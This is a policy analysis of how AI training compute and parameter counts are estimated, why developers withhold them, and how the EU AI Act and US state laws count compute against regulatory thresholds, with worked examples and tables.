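| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 60 | $15 | About 400 billion |

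Erdil modeled how fast and how cheaply a company could run GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. A version about an eighth of GPT-4's size could match GPT-4o's speed and price and leave OpenAI a plausible profit. Erdil warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of two. The starting point, GPT-4's size, is also uncertain because OpenAI has never published it.

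Speed is a weak clue because it depends heavily on hardware, and also on software. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for each user with one common type of network between chips, and about 1,200 with the much faster connections in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. These theoretical limits are 18 times apart for the same model. DeepSeek also got V3 to run 1.8 times as fast by having it predict an extra token at each step.

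Price is an unreliable guide to a model's size because it depends on what the company chooses to charge. DeepSeek cut V3's price from $1.10 to $0.30 per million output tokens without making the model any smaller. In January 2025 OpenAI charged $60 for the same number of tokens from o1, while DeepSeek charged $2.20 for R1, which performed about as well. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's larger profit margin, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about the models' relative sizes from the 27-fold gap. Comparisons with an older model's price also go out of date quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

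Two newer methods test what a model has memorized instead of using its price and speed. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used about 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. A model can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store the fact, and larger models can store more facts. Li fitted a line relating scores to parameter counts for 93 downloadable models. The method's 90 percent range is about a factor of three in either direction, which Li acknowledges is wider than the range for methods based on price and speed.

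Individual estimates also depend heavily on how the test is scored. Critics who removed one scoring rule and corrected faulty questions lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li no longer uses that rule.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a cautious lower limit on a model's size by checking whether the model predicts the next token when given fragments of well-known texts. The method cannot show how much larger the model might be.

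These estimates are also hard to convert into training compute for mixture-of-experts models, because Li's scores correlate more closely with total parameters than with active ones, and the 6ND rule uses the active count.

### How much is missing

Most of the compute figures on Our World in Data's chart are Epoch AI's estimates. The thirtyfold error that Bachler et al. warn of applies to estimates graded speculative, and estimates for well-documented models such as V3 are far more accurate.

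The missing figures are a bigger problem than the inaccurate ones. According to Ritchie, about half of the notable models have no compute figure. Most of the models without one are frontier models, including nearly all the leading ones of the past year. Our World in Data explains that Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, was highly cited, had over a million monthly users, cost over a million dollars to train, or was historically significant.

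The missing figures are mostly the ones that would be most useful. An analyst can track the training compute of downloadable models fairly well, but can't assume that the leading companies' models followed the same trend.

### How a thirtyfold error changes measured progress

The argument for publishing compute is that outsiders could then separate its effects from those of know-how. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do that calculation and how much a bad estimate would distort the result. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best available score rose by about 0.55 a year.

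They related capability to compute with this formula:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k at 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. For frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

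e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The researchers can't observe b directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the effect of compute from a model's score. Any error in the compute figure therefore becomes an error in b. A thirtyfold error in compute shifts b by 0.168 × ln(30), or 0.57, which is about as much as the frontier advances in a year.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and, a year later, another with 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP that scores 0.55 higher. The table shows what an outsider with the correct figure for the first model would conclude from different estimates of the second model's compute.

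| Estimate of the second model's compute | Gain credited to compute | Gain credited to know-how | Apparent fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6-fold |
| 3 times too high | 0.43 | 0.12 | 2-fold |
| 3 times too low | 0.06 | 0.49 | 18-fold |
| 30 times too high | 0.82 | -0.27 | None; 5 times more needed |
| 30 times too low | -0.32 | 0.87 | 180-fold |

With a thirtyfold error, an outsider could conclude that algorithms had got worse or that they had improved extremely fast. Even a threefold error, which Epoch AI's best grade allows, could put the estimated improvement anywhere from 2-fold to 18-fold.

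Real studies use many models, so random errors partly cancel out. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the trend would not change, since it depends only on ratios. Errors that grow over time would distort it. If estimates were accurate at first but 30 times too high three years later, a true 6-fold yearly improvement would look like a 2-fold one. That possibility is worth taking seriously because companies have become more secretive, and Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' compute have typically been too high.

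Better compute figures for the newest models would not remove all the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues estimate a 6-fold improvement, with a range of 1-fold to 50-fold, and attribute much of that range to k. To measure k, they needed families of models that a developer had trained in different sizes with the same methods and data. They had enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The first two imply yearly improvements of 5-fold and 4-fold, and the third implies 20-fold, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Narrowing the range would require compute figures for whole families, including the smaller models.

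## Why developers withhold the numbers

Developers have given only brief reasons for keeping training compute and parameter counts private. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Anthropic has called its compute figures proprietary and argued in late 2026 that details of its research could help rivals move faster. Critics suspect other motives, such as avoiding scrutiny of costs or energy use. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina see "no good reason" to withhold a compute total.

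OpenAI gave the same two reasons for withholding several details, including model size, training compute and the training method. A good reason for withholding the method may be a weak one for withholding the parameter count or the compute total, because a competitor could follow a published method but would learn only a single number from either figure.

### What a rival could learn

A compute total alone is of little use to a rival. It becomes more useful alongside the model's test scores, which companies usually publish, and its active parameter count.

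Suppose a company trains a model using 10^25 FLOP, and a rival needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the same scores. If the company published its figure, the rival would learn that its own methods were one-fifth as efficient. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, so the rival would be roughly 11 months behind.

The rival could also rearrange the 6ND rule to find out how much text the company used:

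10^25 ÷ (6 × 50 × 10^9) ≈ 33 trillion tokens

That is about 670 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. A company might train a small model on so much text because it expects heavy use, since a smaller model costs less every time someone uses it. (If reinforcement learning took up much of the total, the true number of pretraining tokens would be lower.)

The active parameter count also gives a rough minimum for what the model costs to run. Processing a million tokens would take about 10^17 operations. On an H100 that runs at 40 percent of its peak speed and rents for $2 an hour, this would cost about 14 cents. Generating text would cost more, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Still, a rival that saw the company charging $10 for a million tokens would know it had plenty of room to charge less.

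From these calculations, the rival would learn that a fivefold saving is possible, though not how to achieve it. Its managers could then justify assigning researchers to find it.

Companies have sometimes used one another's figures as targets. After OpenAI published that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, AI21 Labs built a model with 178 billion in 2021, and Meta built one with 175 billion in 2022. OpenAI had also described GPT-3's design and training at length, so the parameter count was only part of the information available to the two companies.

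It is less clear how much rivals would learn today. They can measure how fast one another's models respond, and they have trained similar models themselves, so they can probably estimate the unpublished figures better than Epoch AI can. If so, publication would benefit the public more than competitors.

### Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic made its fullest case for secrecy when METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists "training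 compute in each domain" among the data.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and described this as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

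Brinsa reports that METR did not endorse this reasoning and warned readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 paper behind the 6ND rule, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

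The British House of Commons committee on business and science then asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, again citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding up other developers. White accepted that withholding the full report "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

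Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material. But Byrne pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Byrne's point seems right, because competition is a reason to keep information from competitors, not from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic could argue that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but White does not make that argument in the letter.

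The redactions are weak evidence about compute totals in particular, because METR's material also included forecasts, staff interviews and detailed measurements of training. Anthropic could have had good reasons to protect those even if publishing a FLOP total alone would have done no harm.

METR was able to publish one conclusion about compute. According to Brinsa, it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It judged that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase by October 2026, with a subjective estimate of roughly 80 percent. The public therefore has a partial answer, for one company, to Our World in Data's question about compute and know-how, but has to trust METR that it is correct.

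Anthropic's reticence does not always protect it from rivals. Brinsa notes that Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That wording probably would not have helped another developer.

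### Where competition fails as an explanation

Worry about competition would explain why the companies with the most capable models are generally the most secretive, but a company worried mainly about competition would have little reason to keep a figure secret once it had lost its commercial value. OpenAI has still not published the total compute used to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. If efficiency has improved about sixfold a year since then, a developer could now match GPT-4 with several hundred times less compute, and the original total would be almost useless to a competitor.

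OpenAI and Anthropic have also published data useful to competitors when they saw a reason to. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI's pretraining loss data "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve. Loss is arguably more revealing than a compute total, because it measures how well pretraining worked.

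Anthropic may have published something it had recently redacted. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's loss scores. If he is right, Anthropic withheld the scores in early November because it considered them too useful to rivals, then released a version of them a month later.

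Disclosure therefore does cause competitive harm, but companies seem able to bear it. The risk of that harm explains why they withhold the numbers for a new model much better than it explains why they still withhold them for an old one.

### Whether a compute total is dangerous

OpenAI did not explain how publishing GPT-4's details would affect safety. The most obvious worry is that it would help someone else build a dangerous model.

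A compute total would help that person plan a budget. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million hours on H100 chips, or roughly 8,000 chips running for a year. But someone with the chips but not the methods would get a much weaker model. A training recipe is more dangerous because it reduces the number of chips needed. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a year of progress in methods would cut the 8,000 chips to about 1,300.

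A more specific worry arose in December 2026, after Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, for instance, would make research public on the assumption that inspectors could watch every chip cluster large enough to exploit it. If frontier models take less compute than the planners supposed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon be dangerous too.

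Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had referred only to "most" of its models, so the most capable ones could well have used more. Even if backslashN is right, the claim is a poor argument for secrecy. The small clusters would be just as dangerous if Anthropic had said nothing, and governments would be less likely to monitor them. Anyone designing an agreement needs to know how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

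Publishing parameter counts raises a different security problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Knowing the count would help someone planning to steal the model estimate how much data they had to smuggle out and how much hardware they would need to run it. This is only a modest reason to withhold the total parameter count, since a thief who had already broken into the company's network could look up the file sizes.

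Anthropic's point about accelerating other developers can also be a safety argument. If AI is advancing dangerously fast, as Dario Amodei argues, helping slower companies catch up harms everyone. That is a serious reason to protect training methods but only a weak reason to withhold a compute total, which could motivate a rival without showing it what to do. Byrne was less charitable, writing that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

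Neither safety argument justifies keeping the figures from governments or auditors, who would not use them to build a competing model. OpenAI recognized this in 2023 when it planned to share technical details with chosen third parties.

### Whether the numbers mislead

Critics of these figures also point out that the figures have become a poorer guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 have the same parameter counts, and Epoch AI estimates that the main phase of reinforcement learning added a little under a fifth to the compute used for pretraining. Someone comparing the two on size or compute would have expected almost no difference, but R1 became much better at problems that require reasoning.

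The leading American models show the same effect in their pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on the 6ND rule and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, gives two examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 should have been stronger than o3 because its loss was lower, but it scored 137 to o3's 149.

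Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's data that the company's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining, and an outsider who followed only model size or only pretraining compute would have missed most of it.

This problem is worst for parameter counts. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers, or store many parameters and use few of them for each token, and a single count would show neither. A compute total that covers every stage of training is less affected, because it at least includes the reinforcement learning.

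Kaplan raised these problems as drawbacks of using loss to set limits on AI development, and published Anthropic's loss curve in the same article. Publishing a number that could mislead, with an explanation, is a sensible approach. Companies already do something similar when they publish benchmark scores with notes on how they ran the tests. For compute, a company could separate pretraining from reinforcement learning and state whether a larger model helped train the one it released. For parameters, it could give both the total and active counts. Withholding these numbers leaves people to rely on rough estimates.

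### Motives that critics infer

Companies don't say they withhold figures to avoid regulation, bad publicity or awkward questions from investors, so the evidence for these motives is circumstantial.

**Legal thresholds.** A company might prefer not to reveal how close its models are to a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. This cannot be why OpenAI stopped publishing its figures, because it stopped seven months before the US government first set a threshold at that level. A company that keeps a figure from the public must still report it to a regulator if the law requires it, but secrecy could make it harder for outsiders to notice a failure to report.

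Legal thresholds may affect which facts companies reveal. When Anthropic eventually commented on its training compute, it gave an upper bound for most of its models instead of totals, and that bound was the common legal threshold. Anthropic may have wanted to show how little compute it needed, but it could just as easily have had regulators in mind.

**Energy.** Bachler and co-authors note that if AI progress depends on ever more compute, that dependence has obvious implications for future energy use and the environment. A company that feared criticism on these grounds would presumably hide its energy use and emissions first. Yet for Llama 4, Meta reported its carbon emissions and 7.38 million GPU-hours of training while omitting the FLOP total. At 30 to 50 percent utilization, those hours imply roughly 0.8 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the omission hid very little.

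Publishing a training compute total would reveal roughly what the training cost, but this would not make Anthropic look extravagant, because a much larger figure is already public. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 70 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour, or less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Publishing such a total would be more likely to prompt questions about where the rest of the money went.

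**Investors.** That small sum could worry investors for another reason. They value a leading AI company partly because they believe few others can afford to compete with it. If its models cost far less to train than people assume, competitors might find them easier to match. But a low total could equally suggest that the company is unusually efficient, which investors would like.

In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic reported a quarterly loss, as the rules required, but left out its token volumes and costs, which no rule clearly demands. This suggests that the law affected what the company disclosed more than the wish to avoid embarrassment did. Strauss and O'Reilly expect the filing to set a precedent for other AI companies preparing to go public. If regulators accept the omissions, those companies will have little reason to disclose more.

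The explanation that fits the evidence best is that developers gain little by disclosing first. A company that publishes its compute helps its rivals and gets almost nothing back. AI21 Labs still came third in the transparency index after it stopped disclosing its total. The lack of reward would also explain why OpenAI still keeps GPT-4's figure secret. Normal procedure favors withholding too. Cotra complains that evaluators such as METR have to justify in advance everything they want to make public, whereas companies don't have to justify withholding it.

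The exchange of loss data in late 2026 suggests that companies hold back partly because the others do. OpenAI went first, and Cotra and others praised it publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked the company and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to follow. Kaplan said that companies rarely share this kind of data and described Anthropic's release as "responding in kind". This is only one case, and OpenAI and Anthropic had an unusual reason to cooperate because both were already promoting shared limits on AI development.

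### What the developers that publish had to lose

IBM and Writer risked very little by publishing their FLOP totals, because OpenAI or Google could learn almost nothing useful from the total for a small model far from the frontier.

DeepSeek had more to lose because its models compete with the leading American ones. But it had already released V3's weights, so any rival could count the parameters and measure what the model cost to run. The figures it published also advertised its efficiency, though they did not include a FLOP total. Pretraining V3 cost only about $5.3 million by Epoch AI's estimate, which made the company look formidable.

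Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models of its day when Meta released it in July 2024, yet Meta published its parameter count, token count and compute total. That makes it the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks frontier competition makes secrecy necessary. But Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, made its money from advertising, so a rival that learned what Llama cost to run could not take much business from Meta by charging less for a similar model.

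But Meta then published no FLOP total for Llama 4, although it still relied on advertising and still released the weights. Having less to lose evidently made disclosure easier but didn't ensure that it continued. Wan and colleagues found a similar reversal across all the subjects in their index. Among the six companies that appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

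These cases mostly fit the idea that companies publish when they have little to lose. They cannot show how much a company that depends on selling access to a frontier model would lose by publishing today, because no such company has recently published its figures in full. Wan and colleagues treat the downsides of transparency as an open question.

### Which reasons apply to which number

The table gives a judgment on how well each reason supports withholding each figure from the public.

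| Reason | Training compute total | Parameter counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals efficiency to rivals | Moderate for a new model, weak for an old one | Weak |
| Reveals running costs to rivals | Very weak | Strong for the active count |
| Reveals training methods | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Helps someone build a dangerous model | Weak | Weak |
| Helps someone steal a model | Does not apply | Weak, and only for the total count |
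| Misleads readers | Weak if it covers all training | Moderate if the company gives only one count |

The table omits the inferred motives because they might explain a company's silence without justifying it. These motives are also almost entirely about compute, since thresholds, energy use and training costs all depend on how much computation a company performs. An outsider can't work out any of these from a parameter count without also knowing the token count.

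The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for active parameters than for compute, which is the figure Our World in Data wants. A company could also avoid much of the competitive harm by waiting. If it published each model's total compute a year after release, rivals would learn how efficient the company had been a year earlier, and efficiency might have improved sixfold since then. Researchers could still use the late data to measure how much of AI's progress had come from compute.

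## What developers must report to governments, and how compute is counted

The EU's AI Act requires developers to record each model's parameter count and training compute, and regulators who obtain the figures must keep them confidential. California and New York use compute only to decide which developers their laws cover. None of these laws requires a developer to publish either number.

### What the AI Act requires

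The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models those are. As a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much compute it took. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission enforces the rules and will base its decisions on the guidelines.

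Developers must keep technical documentation for every general-purpose model. Prighter's *Annex XI*, a compliance firm's copy of the Act's list of required contents, includes "the architecture and number of parameters". SpringLex's *Annex 11*, another copy, shows later items, including training compute, training time and energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know how much energy it used may estimate it from the compute figure.

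Developers have to provide this documentation only at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Many open-source models are exempt, unless they pose what the Act calls "systemic risk".

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total training compute before it starts the main pretraining run. If it expects to pass the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it must track its compute and notify the Commission if the total later looks likely to pass 10^25. The Commission may therefore learn how much compute a company plans to use months before the public hears of the model.

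The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer estimated it. It doesn't have to include the parameter count. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply evidence and obey the rules while the Commission decides. The Commission strongly advises developers who make that argument to include the number of parameters and training examples.

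### Who sees the figures

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, includes a standard form for the documentation. Developers that didn't sign, such as Meta, still have to document the same facts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, says the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to the code instead.

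The form specifies who may receive each entry. The AI Office can obtain the total number of parameters, while companies that build products on the model get only a broad range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion.

| Information | AI Office | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks | No | No |
| Training compute | In the notice, or on request | No | No |
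| Parameter count | On request | A range | No |
| Training time and energy | On request | No | No |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last item has to be public. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists it among the duties the AI Office now enforces. The code encourages developers to consider publishing the rest of their documentation.

The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, as far as trade secrets allow. A listing would suggest that a model had passed 10^25 FLOP, but would not show by how much. It would not prove that the model had passed the threshold either, because the Commission can also designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

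### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

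The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a partner at Prighter, which represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler wrote that the office had been very cooperative before the requests and now expected companies to have their documents ready. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office still prefers technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

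The AI Office has few people to check what it receives. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. Those staff also have more urgent work than recalculating FLOP totals. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents.

According to the same Future of Life Institute newsletter, three nonprofits (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about compute use.

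### American rules

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule under President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days.

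All of this was confidential. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Developers must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as its intended uses and restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

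Developers don't have to state a model's compute in any of these documents. An outsider could reasonably suspect that a model with an SB 53 report was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but a company might voluntarily publish the same information for a model trained with less.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The state later amended the act to follow SB 53 more closely. When it takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but won't have to publish their compute.

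Congress has several proposals but has not passed a comparable law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). They would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results.

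*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after similar criticism from safety advocates, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

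| Law or proposal | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | How it uses compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | To decide coverage, and as a figure reported in confidence |
| 2023 executive order | 10^26 | Revoked | To decide coverage, with confidential reports on training and clusters |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | To decide coverage |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Begins January 2027 | To decide coverage |
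| Anthropic's draft bill | 10^25 | Under revision | To decide coverage, by press accounts |

### How the Commission counts compute

The guidelines contain the more detailed counting rules. Their general principle is that a developer should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used to update its parameters directly. The table shows how the Commission applies this to the 10^25 threshold.

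| Counts toward the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |
| Writing synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded text | Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training every model whose weights the developer merged into this one | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs taught this one |
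| Later training of the same model, even after release | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| | Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning |

The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one main pretraining run as the same model, so the compute used to train successive versions adds up. A model could therefore pass 10^25 FLOP long after its release.

Developers may count operations from the model's design or estimate them from chip-hours, as Epoch AI does. The guidelines give the 6ND rule for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The rule would wrongly put DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, above the 10^25 threshold if it were applied to the model's total parameter count.

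Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Companies could follow the same rules for the figures they publish, which would largely answer Kevin Lacker's objection that their counts would not be comparable.

The estimate has to be accurate, in the developer's best judgment, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. That is loose for a number with two significant figures, but much tighter than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best grade. It would also be accurate enough to measure progress. In the earlier example of a sixfold improvement, a 30 percent error in the second model's figure would put the result between about fourfold and eightfold.

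Secrecy about compute makes the law itself harder to apply. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, but the company often can't find out how much the original used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the guidelines, the company should then compare the compute it used for the modification with a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

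### The same model above and below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 1.0 × 10^24. One trillion of the training tokens are synthetic. A larger model, with 500 billion parameters, wrote three trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best third. Writing takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token:

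2 × (500 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The developer trained the larger model on 20 trillion tokens, which took 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Each row of the table adds one more item to the count.

| What the developer counts | Running total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 8.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Writing the synthetic text it kept | 9.2 × 10^24 | No |
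| Writing the text it discarded | 1.12 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training the larger model | 7.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The Commission's rules count compute through the fourth row, which puts the total above the threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission. If the developer made all the synthetic text publicly accessible, the total would fall to 8.2 × 10^24 and the developer would not have to notify the Commission, even though the model would be the same. An honest estimate of 8.7 × 10^24 would also be below the threshold and within the permitted error.

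The rules also differ between jurisdictions. If every compute figure in the example were ten times larger, the model's total would be 1.12 × 10^26 FLOP under the EU's rules. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so on a narrow reading the total there would be 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 would not apply to the model.

The most important exclusion is the compute used to train a larger model that a smaller one learns from. Leaving it out avoids counting the same compute again for every small model trained this way, but it also lets a very capable small model have a low official total. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it first passed, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million.

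### Whether thresholds still work

Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a problem for California and New York because their laws use that figure as a threshold. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report for each frontier model, so a leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would not need one. If the developer had trained any other model above the threshold, the law would still cover it and require it to have a safety framework.

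The largest models may remain above the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov considered a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and newer methods are about three times as efficient. Matching that model today would then take about 10^26 FLOP, right at the threshold. Both inputs are guesses, but if they are right, further efficiency gains would put a comparable model below the threshold.

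Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as in Anthropic's draft, would match the EU's threshold and bring more of these models under the rules, probably including many of Anthropic's own. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, this tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of efficiency gains.

A low threshold also covers companies far from the frontier. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, warned that Anthropic's draft would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about the numbers, since 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the chip prices used earlier, which a well-funded startup can afford.

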